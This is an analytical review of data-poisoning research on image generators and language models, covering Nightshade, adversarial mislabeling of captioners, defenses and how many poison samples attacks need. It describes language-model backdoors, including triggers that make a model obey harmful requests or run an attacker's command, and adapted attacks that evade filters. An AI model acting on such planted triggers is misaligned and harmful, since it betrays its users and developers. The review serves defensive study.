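Wu and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 13 image generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Nvidia's SANA. They found no information about the training captions of SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX. Of the remaining ten models, only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 predate DALL-E 3, and the other eight all used machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, while the other developers used ones that anyone can download. Nine of these ten models were trained at least partly on pictures from the internet.

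Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the same practice on a larger scale. *Lens* (2026) describes generating a paragraph of up to 500 words for every picture in a set named Lens-800M. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) reports using short and long captions in two languages, plus special captions for artistic style and visible text.

Many developers still keep some of the original text, mainly because captioning models don't recognize everything. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) says that web captions supply real-world knowledge, such as the names of plants and cartoon characters, that machine-written captions often lack. Qwen-Image's developers trained it on a mixture of original captions, new captions and captions that combined the two. In the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), Xu, Yu and colleagues used the original caption 20% of the time when a picture had both an original and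 a machine-written caption.

Other developers give the captioner the web text. In *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), the captioner checks whether the text is informative and, if so, includes its details in the new caption, so that "dog" becomes "Corgi Dog". *Z-Image* (2025) gives the captioner information that came with the picture, and also occasionally uses the original text in training. By contrast, *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses captions written from the picture alone, and *SeFi-Image* (2026) instructs the captioner to describe only what is visible.

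### What happens to each kind of poison

Replacing the original captions with machine-written ones usually repairs poison that relies on mismatched captions. If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog, the captioning model writes that it shows a cat, and the pair becomes a clean sample. The same happens to a picture that someone swapped in after buying an expired domain, as long as the developer generates the captions after downloading the pictures. A public list of links with machine-written captions would still be vulnerable to swapped pictures, because the captions would describe the original ones.

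Some false captions survive when developers keep some of the web text. At MOSS-Image's rate of keeping it 20% of the time, an attacker would need roughly 5,000 mismatched pairs to have the effect of 1,000. An alignment filter would then remove most of those pairs. The developers of Qwen-Image and Z-Image both apply such filters to the original captions.

False text that a captioner includes in its own description might be harder to catch. A captioner can distinguish a cat from a dog, but it may be unable to detect that a web page names the wrong village or the wrong painter. Developers keep web text because it supplies such names, many of which are rare. Recaptioning therefore probably protects "dog" better than it protects the name of a little-known painter. No published test appears to measure how often captioners repeat false names.

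Recaptioning barely weakens optimized poison. The captioner correctly describes a Nightshade image of a dog, but the image keeps its altered features. Shan and colleagues tested this by replacing all the captions in a poisoned dataset with new ones written by the BLIP model. The new captions often included the poisoned concept or a related one, and the attack success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points for both the model trained from scratch and SDXL. They attribute this to most captioners being built on alignment models such as CLIP, which Nightshade's alterations barely affect.

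This test may overstate how well optimized poison survives today's pipelines. Nightshade is effective partly because its captions focus on the poisoned concept, and BLIP may preserve that focus because it typically writes one short sentence. A modern captioner might write a long paragraph mostly about the lawn, the fence and the light, which would spread the false association over many words besides "dog". However, developers also train on short captions to prepare their models for short prompts. Xu and colleagues, for example, sampled short, medium and long captions equally often when all three were available.

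### Misleading the captioner

Wu and colleagues developed an attack, which they call adversarial mislabeling, that uses the captioner to create poison. To make a model draw statues for "cat", the attacker starts with a picture of a statue, the destination concept, and alters it faintly so that the captioner describes a cat. The developer then trains on a statue captioned as a cat. The attacker doesn't need to write a false caption or know which image generator the developer is training.

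Nightshade misleads the generator's own encoder. Adversarial mislabeling misleads the captioner's encoder instead, and the generator receives a nearly ordinary picture of a statue.

Wu and colleagues tested three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, with 25 pairs of concepts from each of two image collections. They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the poisoned concept, didn't name the destination and fitted a picture of the poisoned concept better than one of the destination. The attack succeeded for 71% to 73% of pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and 89% to 93% of those from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. They suggest that the plain backgrounds of many LAION pictures leave less room to hide an alteration. Asking CogVLM for a caption in five different ways, from very brief to highly detailed, made little difference.

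They then used the false captions to poison image generators, with the same setup as in their baseline test of ordinary mismatched captions. With pictures from Photo-Concept-Bucket and captions by CogVLM, the share of wrong pictures was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, smaller doses also worked:

| Poison samples per concept | Wrong pictures |
|---|---|
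| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

The team also trained one Stable Diffusion 1.5 model from scratch on about 500,000 image-caption pairs. The data included 500 poison samples for each poisoned concept, which together made up 2.5% of the total, and 97% of the model's images for those concepts were wrong.

These doses count only pictures that the captioner mislabeled. At a success rate of 72%, an attacker would need to get about 174 altered pictures into the dataset to obtain 125 false captions. The results confirm that a misled captioner produces effective poison. But because up to a quarter of the data in each update was poisoned, they don't show that a few hundred pictures would be enough in a full-scale dataset.

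### When the captioner is unknown

Alterations computed for one captioner misled other captioners less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues raised this rate by computing each alteration against several publicly available image encoders at once. The resulting alterations misled LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81%, but CogVLM only 19%, probably because CogVLM's encoder differs more from those used in the attack.

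They also tried two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's mislabeled 42% of the altered pictures and Google's mislabeled 45%. The team then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mislabeled pictures, and the paper's headline figure of over 73% refers to this stage. When the model was trained with Microsoft's captions, 82% of its pictures for the poisoned concepts were wrong, compared with 73% for Google's.

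An attacker could test pictures on such a service before posting them and keep only those that work, so a mislabeling rate below 50% makes the attack more work but doesn't stop it. An attacker can't do this with a developer's private captioner. The commercial test covered only the four pairs of concepts that had been easiest to mislabel in earlier tests. When the researchers told both companies about the weakness, Microsoft replied that it did not consider the weakness to have a security impact.

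The captioners in these experiments are now old, and Wu and colleagues' results don't show how easily an attacker could mislead the models developers have used more recently, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. Technical reports often name the captioner, and many captioners are free to download, so an attacker could target a specific one. But the attacker has to alter a picture before posting it, and a developer may caption it years later with a model that didn't exist then. The low success rate on CogVLM suggests that this delay could protect developers if captioners' encoders keep changing.

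### Protecting the captioner

The alteration matters only when the captioner reads the picture, so a developer can give the captioner a slightly degraded copy and train on the original. Wu and colleagues tried this with JPEG compression, blur and random noise. They then tested an adapted attack that accounted for compression when computing the alteration and also raised the picture's CLIP similarity to the false caption. These tests again used the four easiest pairs of concepts.

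| Change to the captioner's copy | False captions, basic attack | Wrong pictures, basic attack | False captions, adapted attack | Wrong pictures, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

Compression completely stopped the basic attack with almost no downside, but it hardly affected the adapted attack. The adapted attack also remained fairly effective after blur and noise, even though the researchers hadn't designed it to withstand them. The version aimed at unknown captioners was similarly robust, with 70% to 83% of its pictures still mislabeled after each change.

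The alignment filter followed the same pattern. CLIP had removed all the basic poison at a false positive rate of 5%, but it removed only 6% of the adapted poison. The adapted attack assumes that the attacker knows the defense in detail, including the model behind the filter. This knowledge may matter less than it seems, because the filter also removed only 13% of the pictures made for unknown captioners, which Wu and colleagues hadn't designed to evade it. Several of the encoders used to make those pictures were versions of CLIP, though, so a filter built on a very different model might do better.

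Purification with DiffPure reduced false captions to 1.7%, even against the adapted attack. But it also degraded clean pictures so much that their captions got worse, with average CLIP similarity falling from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset would then fall below the usual similarity threshold of 0.2. A model trained with these captions drew no birds when the prompt asked for two small birds on rocks.

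Cleaning 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one GPU, or about 45 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a web-scale dataset. Newer hardware would reduce the time, and newer cleaning methods might do less damage. The DiffPure model was trained on ImageNet, whose images are less varied than those on the web, which may explain part of the damage.

Using several captioners helps only if the developer chooses well among their captions. Wu and colleagues copied a method from SANA in which three captioners each describe a picture and one caption is chosen with the help of CLIP scores. When the choice was highly random, 38% of the altered pictures received a false caption, and 60% of the pictures the poisoned model generated were wrong. When the system always took the caption with the highest score, these figures rose to 99% and 84%, because the adapted attack had raised the false caption's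 score.

A developer could instead discard any picture that the captioners describe in conflicting ways. An attacker would then have to make all of them name the same wrong thing. Wu and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and they consider it impractical to verify captions for millions of pictures. Some developers now do something similar for at least part of their data. In LLaDA-Image, one model compares each caption with its picture and removes captions that mention things that aren't there. That model is also one of the two captioners, so an alteration that causes it to write a wrong caption may also cause it to approve that caption.

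### Longer captions and sparse concepts

Recaptioning also changes how many clean pictures oppose an attack. In a dataset of $N$ pictures, let $v(c)$ be the share that show a concept $c$, and $p(c)$ the share of those pictures whose captions name it. The number of pairs that directly connect the word with a correct picture is then

$$N\,v(c)\,p(c)$$

Recaptioning leaves $v(c)$ unchanged but can greatly increase $p(c)$, because long captions mention things that alt text leaves out, such as a dog in the background. It also removes captions that name something absent, such as the many "kitchen" captions on pictures without a kitchen. The number of captions that mention a concept could therefore fall even as the number of useful image-caption pairs rises.

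The effect depends on what the captioner recognizes. In Verma and colleagues' sample, only one of the 52 captions for pictures of Abraham Lincoln named him. A captioner that always named him would make his name 52 times as common, while one that always wrote "a bearded man in a dark coat" would remove his name from the data. Everyday objects should become less sparse, but some species, dishes and minor artists may become sparser unless developers keep the web text. The developers of Lens try to prevent this by instructing the captioner to name famous landmarks, people, characters and dishes.

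Common concepts would remain sparse relative to the whole dataset even if recaptioning greatly increased the number of captions containing them. If it tripled the number of "dog" captions in LAION-Aesthetic, they would still make up only about 0.3% of the total. An update of 100,000 pairs with the same frequencies would contain 300 clean "dog" captions. If 1,000 poison samples survived recaptioning, they would make up 77% of the "dog" captions. No published experiment appears to have repeated a poisoning attack with short and long captions for the same pictures, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

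### What curated datasets keep out

A developer who trained only on licensed pictures would avoid attacks that depend on posting images on the web or buying expired domains. An attacker would instead have to submit pictures to the licensor or tamper with its collection. A human reviewer at a picture agency might notice a false caption but would probably miss a faint alteration to the image. Licensed pictures are often only part of the training data, however. *WeLM-Image* (2026) started with about 5 billion pictures from internal, licensed, public and internet sources, so planted images could still have entered its pipeline.

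Filtering reduced that pool to 0.6 billion pictures by removing small, blurry, duplicate and unsafe ones, among others. Such filters can help an attacker whose samples are sharp and attractive. If they passed all the poison but removed 88% of the other pictures, the poison fraction would rise about eightfold. Wu and colleagues tested an automatic quality filter on their altered pictures and found that it removed 6% of them at a false positive rate of 5%, hardly better than chance. LLaDA-Image's filters keep only lightly compressed pictures with more than about a million pixels, in which a faint alteration is most likely to survive.

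Resizing could be a greater obstacle to optimized poison. Qwen-Image, Z-Image and MOSS-Image all began training with pictures about 256 pixels wide, and shrinking a picture to that size may erase an alteration computed at full size. In Z-Image, this low-resolution stage took slightly more than half of the computing time for pretraining and provided most of the model's basic visual knowledge. However, later stages use larger pictures, and an attacker might be able to design alterations that survive shrinking. Resizing also doesn't remove a false caption written by a misled captioner.

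Deduplication does little against an attack that uses different pictures. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes keeping only one picture from a group if their similarity exceeds 0.99, which removes copies of one cat picture but not pictures of different cats. Several pipelines also remove AI-generated pictures, which would catch mismatched poison built from such images, as in Ding and colleagues' experiments. Nightshade samples start as real photographs, and it isn't clear whether detectors of AI-generated pictures would flag them.

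Developers also actively search for pictures of rare concepts, which *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes as an increasingly common alternative to passive scraping. These searches could add clean pictures of a poisoned concept, but they could also add more poisoned ones if the pictures come from the open web.

Z-Image's developers use a model's mistakes to find and remove the training data responsible. They search the training set for items that resemble a bad output or its prompt. If mismatched captions made a model draw cats for "dog", a search with one of those outputs could find cat pictures whose captions mention dogs. Optimized poison would be harder to trace, because the search would probably treat the altered images as ordinary pictures of dogs.

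Synthetic data keeps outsiders from planting pictures directly, but its safety depends on how developers make it. About 5% of Qwen-Image's data consists of text that a program rendered onto backgrounds or templates, so no image generator could pass on its errors. If developers use a generator to produce pictures of rare concepts, any poison in that generator can spread to the new dataset. The generator may produce a cat when the prompt specifies a dog, and if the prompt then serves as the caption, the picture and caption won't match. Recaptioning the generated pictures would correct most such pairs, since the new captions would describe what the pictures show.

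## Whether more clean data weakens the poison

Some poison will get past filters and captioners. A developer might still hope to dilute it with clean data, since a training set can grow by hundreds of millions of pairs while an attacker plants a few hundred. Whether this works depends on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of poison samples, their fraction of the whole training set, or their share of the data for the targeted concept.

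Suppose a dataset has $N$ pairs and a concept has semantic frequency $s$, so that about $sN$ clean pairs concern it. The number of poison samples $n$ that an attacker needs could follow any of these rules:

| What decides success | Poison samples needed | If the dataset grows tenfold | "Night" compared with "alien" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison count | $n = k$ | no change | the same number |
| Poison fraction | $n = \rho N$ | ten times as many | the same number |
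| Per-concept share | $n = r\,sN$ | ten times as many | about 140 times as many for "night" |

Here $k$, $\rho$ and $r$ are constants. Strictly, $r$ is the ratio of poison to clean samples about the concept, but when $r$ is small it is almost the same as the per-concept share. The rules also differ on the effect of unrelated data, since adding a hundred million pictures of buildings would protect "dragon" only if the poison fraction mattered.

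### A ratio of about 2%

Shan and colleagues tested the effect of more clean data on the model they trained from scratch. They added clean LAION pairs about the poisoned concept and related ones, then measured how many Nightshade samples it took to push the attack success rate above 90%. That number rose linearly with the amount of related clean data and averaged 2% of it.

This result counts against the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned pictures, because that number would have stayed level. It also fits poorly with a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, because extra pictures of one concept add little to a dataset of a million pairs. The poisoned share of that concept's pictures explains the result best. Clean data is therefore an inefficient defense, because a developer has to add about 50 clean pictures of a concept to make an attacker add one more poisoned picture.

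The 2% figure doesn't quite match the main experiments. An average concept in this model had 2,260 related clean pairs, and 2% of that is 45. Yet 50 samples produced wrong pictures only 70% to 80% of the time, while 200 samples reached 96%. The number needed for 90% is therefore between 50 and 200, or about 2% to 9% of the clean pairs.

One way to reconcile the figures is a line that doesn't start at zero:

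$$n \approx n_0 + r\,n_c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of related clean samples and $n_0$ is the number of poison samples a model needs to learn a false association when nothing opposes it. With $r$ at 2%, $n_0$ would be between about 5 and 155. Nobody has measured $n_0$ for an image generator, but something like it would help explain several results below.

### Extrapolating to 600 million pairs

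No one appears to have published an experiment that poisons a full-scale model during training from scratch. The following estimates are extrapolations that Shan and colleagues did not make. Each is the product of the 2% ratio, the concept's semantic frequency in LAION-Aesthetic, and 600 million pairs. The last column assumes 94 seconds per sample on one graphics card, the average time Nightshade took.

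| Concept | Related clean pairs | Poison samples needed | Poison fraction | Time to compute the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 72,000 | 1,400 | 0.0002% | 1.6 days |
| dragon | 624,000 | 12,500 | 0.002% | 14 days |
| average attacked concept | 986,000 | 20,000 | 0.003% | 21 days |
| night | 10,100,000 | 200,000 | 0.03% | 220 days |

On these estimates, the 100 samples that made Nightshade well known would be far too few to poison even "alien" in a model trained from scratch at this scale. One determined person could still produce enough poison for "alien" or "dragon", though they might not be able to get it all into the dataset. Producing enough for "night" would take a large group.

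The biggest assumption is that the ratio stays at 2% in a dataset 600 times as large. The 2% figure comes from a small model whose training data had a few thousand related pairs for an average concept, whereas "night" would have ten million. A larger model might learn from fewer examples, which would lower the ratio. Better captions would probably raise it, because more of the clean pairs would directly counteract the poison.

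The estimates also assume that the attacker has the right image encoder, that every sample reaches the training set, and that semantic frequency measures the relevant clean data. If the true ratio were 9%, "alien" would take about 6,400 samples and "night" about 900,000. Poisoning with mismatched captions would take many more. It took nearly 1,000 samples to reach 90% against 2,260 clean pairs, a ratio of roughly 44%. At that ratio, "alien" would take about 32,000 samples and "dragon" about 275,000.

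### Why finished models look easier to poison

The attacks on Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd succeeded with about 100 Nightshade samples, which seems to contradict these estimates. They probably succeeded with so few because a small update contains few clean pictures of any one concept.

In an update of 100,000 randomly chosen pairs, 100 poison samples make up almost half of the data about dragons, regardless of how many dragon images the model was trained on before.

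| Concept | Related clean pairs in the update | Share held by 100 poison samples | Share if the same 100 were in 600 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 12 | 89% | 0.14% |
| dragon | 104 | 49% | 0.02% |
| night | 1,690 | 6% | 0.001% |

The original training data still offers some resistance. An average concept has about 160 related pairs in such an update. Based on the 2% ratio, the attack should need three poison samples if only those pairs counted, and 20,000 if all 986,000 original samples counted in full. It actually needed around 100, which is far closer to three than to 20,000.

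This makes sense because the old pictures are no longer in the training data. Their influence remains only in the model's weights, and when the poison shifts those weights, only the few dragon pictures in the update counteract it. The 100 or so samples required may therefore be close to $n_0$, the number needed to teach a false association when there is almost no clean data to counter it.

If so, the number of poison samples needed depends heavily on the size of the update. An update of ten million pairs would contain about 10,400 related to dragons, and the 2% ratio alone would add about 200 poison samples. With 100 million pairs, it would add about 2,000. The larger the update, therefore, the more it should behave like training from scratch.

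A developer could get the same protection with less data by mixing in trusted image-text pairs from older datasets. For 100 poison samples to equal only 2% of the clean dragon data, the update would need about 5,000 related clean pairs. A random sample would need about 4.8 million pairs to include that many, but a developer could select 5,000 dragon pairs directly. Doing this for 500 popular concepts would take at most 2.5 million pairs. Nobody seems to have tested this defense against Nightshade.

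### Language models and a constant count

Experiments on language models have found a different pattern. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

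The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

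The pattern held for other behaviors and kinds of training. Souly and colleagues continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding poisoned data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison fraction from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poison samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poison samples required.

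Packing many poison samples into the same training step made each less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive steps that contain poison to learn the behavior. This would explain why there is a minimum count and gives $n_0$ a plausible meaning.

Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but shows that the number needed varies. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden behavior in a model that can call software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend as the poison fraction increased. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than in the earlier experiments.

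For a more complicated behavior, 250 documents may be far too few. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted text that taught a model to run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They then gave the model the usual later stages of training, which Souly and colleagues had not done. Although they used ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack, only a trace of the behavior remained. The number of documents needed is therefore "near-constant" only across dataset sizes, and it can differ between attacks.

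### Why a hidden trigger differs from a common word

The language-model results and the 2% ratio can both be right. A hidden trigger is a phrase that practically never occurs in clean text, so every document that contains it is poison. In the formula above, $n_c$ is then zero whatever the size of the dataset, which leaves only $n_0$. Seen this way, the per-concept share for a trigger is always 100%, and more clean data can't reduce it.

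More clean data weakens poison aimed at a common word such as "dragon". If a dataset grows tenfold, so does the number of correctly captioned dragon images, and each of them counteracts the poison.

Image generators also seem to need only a limited number of pictures to learn something that other data doesn't contradict. This fits Verma and colleagues' estimates of 112 to 527 images for people and art styles in models trained on billions of image-text pairs. The rarest concepts would behave much like triggers. For a snake species with 100 clean pictures, the 2% ratio adds only two poison samples, or 20 if the dataset grows tenfold. A larger dataset would therefore protect a common concept like "night" far better than it would protect the snake species.

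In some cases, clean data even strengthens a triggered attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and it never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

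The same effect appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the classifier mistook patched versions of these for sevens 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%.

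Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poison alone, the trigger and the task always occur together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the odd behavior to the task. Clean examples contain the same task without the behavior, so adding them shifts the link to the trigger. When the researchers removed the name Michael from the poisoned number lists, the effect disappeared.

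Prompt-specific poison has no separate feature of this kind. The word "dog" appears in both clean and poisoned captions, so clean dog pictures contradict the poison instead of helping the model isolate it. More clean data probably won't strengthen an attack on "dog", but it could strengthen one that relies on an unusual phrase.

### A case between the two

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test of this explanation in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted trigger-free text that favored one real brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. Clean text also mentions these brands, so one might expect the required amount of poison to grow with the dataset.

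In these experiments, the poison was set as a fraction of the training text, but larger models trained on more text, so the results can also be compared by the number of poisoned tokens. The model with 65 million parameters trained on roughly 260,000 tokens of poison when the fraction was 0.01%. A model with 709 million parameters trained on about 284,000 when it was 0.001%. Compared with clean models of the same size, the first became 9.5 percentage points more likely to prefer the favored brand and the second 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

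The effect therefore followed the amount of poison more closely than its share of the training text, even though the larger model had about 11 times as much clean text. This may be partly because larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text. It may also be that ordinary text about Citroën and Renault rarely includes a judgment about which is better, so little of it directly counteracts the poison. By contrast, almost any good picture of a dog contradicts the claim that dogs look like cats.

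These results leave open how much competition from clean data matters in a large image generator. A direct test would plant the same number of poison samples for "dog" and for an invented word in datasets of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million image-text pairs. If clean data for a concept weakens the poison, the samples should work about equally well for the invented word at every size, but less well for "dog" as the dataset grows.

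Damage to a model as a whole seems to depend on the poison fraction. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction $\epsilon$ of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Because the loss grows with $\epsilon$, adding clean text reduces the damage. If image generators behave similarly, more clean data should also protect against model implosion.

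### Further training on clean data

A model can also be trained on more clean data after an attack. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then continued training it on random clean image-text pairs from LAION-5B. After 200,000 pairs, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

The poison looks less persistent if we count only the data that could correct it. For an average concept, only about 330 of those 200,000 pairs would have been related, fewer than the 500 poison samples. A developer who knew that "dog" was poisoned could instead train on thousands of correctly captioned dog images. There appears to be no published test of this on Nightshade. Training on one concept alone might also harm others, so the developer would have to mix in some general data.

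Repairing an imploded model is harder because the damage isn't confined to a few concepts. Ding and colleagues poisoned 500 concepts in a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model with optimized samples, then continued training it on clean pairs. The table shows the share of the model's pictures that matched their prompts.

| Clean pairs after the attack | Accurate pictures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% |
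| 10,000 | 70.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% |
| Model that was never poisoned | 90% |

The first 10,000 clean pairs restored about 14 percentage points, but the next 20,000 added only three. After 30,000 pairs, the model had recovered half of what it had lost. The poisoned concepts recovered about as well as the others, at 75% and 72% respectively.

The comparison with 90% may be slightly unfair, because this kind of update seems to reduce accuracy somewhat by itself. The model had recovered nearly two thirds of its loss when measured against the 83% that models with a single poisoned concept reached on other prompts. A developer with an imploded model could also train on far more than 30,000 pairs, but the slow gains after 10,000 suggest that this would be an inefficient repair.

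Results on language models vary with the attack. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger that made the model switch languages. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so it can't correct the behavior directly. The brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded much more. In their largest model, fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the preference shift at the highest poison dose from 19.0 points to 2.6.

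### Returning to an earlier version

Developers normally save versions of a model during training, so they can discard a poisoned update and return to the version before it. Ding and colleagues consider this more efficient than repairing an imploded model. Shan and colleagues see few alternatives, because methods that make a model forget particular training samples don't yet work well at this scale.

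A developer who goes back to the last clean version of the model loses only the training done since then. In these experiments, that would be an update of 100,000 pairs, a tiny fraction of the original training. The developer can find the last clean version by giving the same prompts to each saved version and looking for the point where a concept changes. Companies that have already built their own models on the poisoned version would have to go back as well.

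The developer then has to repeat the update without the poison. If only one concept is poisoned, the developer doesn't need to detect individual poison samples. An update with 100 poison samples for "dragon" contains about 204 pairs related to dragons, and the developer can drop them all. This loses about 0.1% of the clean data, and the earlier model already draws dragons well. If hundreds of concepts are poisoned, dropping all the related pairs could remove much of the update, so discarding the whole batch may be better.

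This approach fails if the poison was present when the model was first trained, because no clean version exists. The developer would have to repair the model or pay to train it again from scratch. But if the 2% ratio holds at full scale, this should be rare for common concepts, because changing them during training from scratch takes thousands of poison samples.

The same reasoning suggests that a developer could counteract a small dose of poison, without finding it, by retraining from scratch on all the old and new data. In that training set, 624,000 related clean pairs would outnumber the 100 samples that ruined "dragon" in an update. Retraining would be a very expensive way to fix one concept, but a developer who already plans to train a new model would get the fix at no extra cost.

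### Whether uploads keep pace with the web

Souly and colleagues argue that larger datasets favor the attacker, because they offer more places to plant poison while the number of poisoned samples required stays nearly the same. But for a common concept in an image generator, that number probably grows with the dataset. If the dataset is a random sample of the web, the attacker needs to poison a fixed share of all online pictures of the concept, roughly 2% for Nightshade, so doubling the number of clean dragon pictures online would double the number of poisoned ones required.

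The share of poisoned images matters even if developers stop enlarging their datasets. If the web grows and the dataset doesn't, the dataset will include fewer of a fixed number of poisoned uploads. An attacker who posts 12,500 poisoned dragon images once and then stops will gradually lose influence over new models whether or not datasets grow.

A large group could keep up more easily. If each of Nightshade's first 250,000 downloads led to ten altered pictures in a dataset of 600 million, those pictures would make up 0.4% of it. If they were spread evenly over all concepts, they would fall short of 2%. If they were concentrated on 100 concepts, each would get 25,000 samples, enough to poison "dragon" but not "night". The users would also have to agree on which other concept each one should be turned into.

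The owner of a concept doesn't need many other people to help poison it. A film studio may control a large share of the pictures of its own characters, and an artist may have posted most of the pictures that carry their name. Shan and colleagues suggest, for example, that Disney could poison its images of Cinderella and coordinate with other companies on a shared concept such as "mermaid". For a studio's character or an artist's name, the clean data grows mainly when the owner posts more pictures, and the owner can poison those as well.

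The number of uploads that reach a training set is the least certain part of any such estimate. Graf and colleagues made the closest available measurement, which covers comments that an attacker posts on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the training-data filters. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13%, or one success for every 750 pages the attacker tries.

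Someone who posts pictures on their own site avoids the first obstacle, so about 4% of the pictures would survive if the other steps were equally strict. At that rate, they would have to post about 35,000 poisoned pictures of aliens to get 1,400 into a dataset, and more than 300,000 of dragons to get 12,500 in. But image pipelines use different filters, and nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for pictures.

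## What the experiments can and cannot show

The estimates for full-scale training extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Those experiments show convincingly that planted samples can change what a model generates for a chosen word, but they are less reliable on how many samples it takes. They also reveal little about commercial models, whose developers filter, recaption and train differently.

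### Did the poison cause the damage?

In attacks on a single concept, the poison almost certainly caused the damage. Shan and colleagues chose the concept to attack, randomly picked the concept whose images would replace it, and varied the number of poison samples. The damage increased with the number of samples and stayed close to the target. On SDXL, for concepts fairly far from the poisoned one, the share of wrong images rose from 22% with 100 Nightshade samples to 55% with 300. For the 1,929 most distant concepts, it stayed at 5% to 6%. If the extra training alone had caused the damage, the distant concepts would have suffered too.

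The advantage of optimized poison over mismatched captions also looks real. Shan and colleagues compared Nightshade on the three finished models with the best result that mismatched captions achieved on any of them, a choice that favored mismatched captions.

The evidence for model implosion needs a better control, because it comes from prompts that nobody attacked. Ding and colleagues included a model updated only with clean pairs, and 90% of its pictures were accurate, which suggests that a small update alone does little harm. However, they mention a learning rate of 0.00004, the value used in the Nightshade experiments, only for the poisoned models. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. If the clean update used a lower rate, the higher rate could have caused some of the damage attributed to poison.

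### What counts as a success

The Nightshade paper's measurements support a weaker claim than its abstract, which says that fewer than 100 samples can "completely control the output of a prompt" in SDXL. With 100 samples, the classifier labeled 85% of the pictures as something other than the poisoned concept. By this measure, if "dog" is poisoned to produce cats, a garbled dog labeled as a sheep counts as much as a perfect cat. The measure is reasonable for an artist who wants to make scraped data useless, but it overstates the success of an attacker who wants one particular picture.

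Clean models also fail this test up to 8% of the time. If a clean model fails at rate $b$ and a poisoned one at rate $a$, the share of otherwise correct pictures that the poison spoiled is roughly

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

With $b$ at 8%, a measured success rate of 77% becomes 75%, and 92% becomes 91%. The correction hardly changes the main results.

A clean-model baseline matters more in the test of art styles. Shan and colleagues poisoned styles and then prompted for paintings by artists known for them, such as Picasso after an attack on cubism. With 200 poison samples, 91% to 96% of the pictures were wrong across 195 artists and four models. This is much broader evidence of bleed-through than the Michael Whelan example, but the results don't include a failure rate for clean models.

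The baseline failure rate could be well above 8%. The classifier normally chose among 30 styles, and the paper's list of styles includes cubism, analytical cubism and synthetic cubism. A convincing Picasso could therefore count as a failure if the classifier assigned it to the wrong kind of cubism. Still, the failure rate rose from about 80% with 100 samples to at least 96% with 300, and a high baseline alone can't explain that increase.

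Human raters generally gave the attacks higher success rates than the classifier did, for example 82% against 77% for 500 mismatched pairs. The headline figures mostly come from the classifier, so they are probably not too high on average. But the 185 raters scored only 20 pictures each, or 3,700 in total. Even if all those pictures came from attacks with the same number of mismatched pairs, dividing them among 121 concepts and four models would leave fewer than eight ratings per combination. The ratings are enough to check the overall success rate, but there are too few per concept to identify any that resisted the attack.

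### CLIP as a measuring instrument

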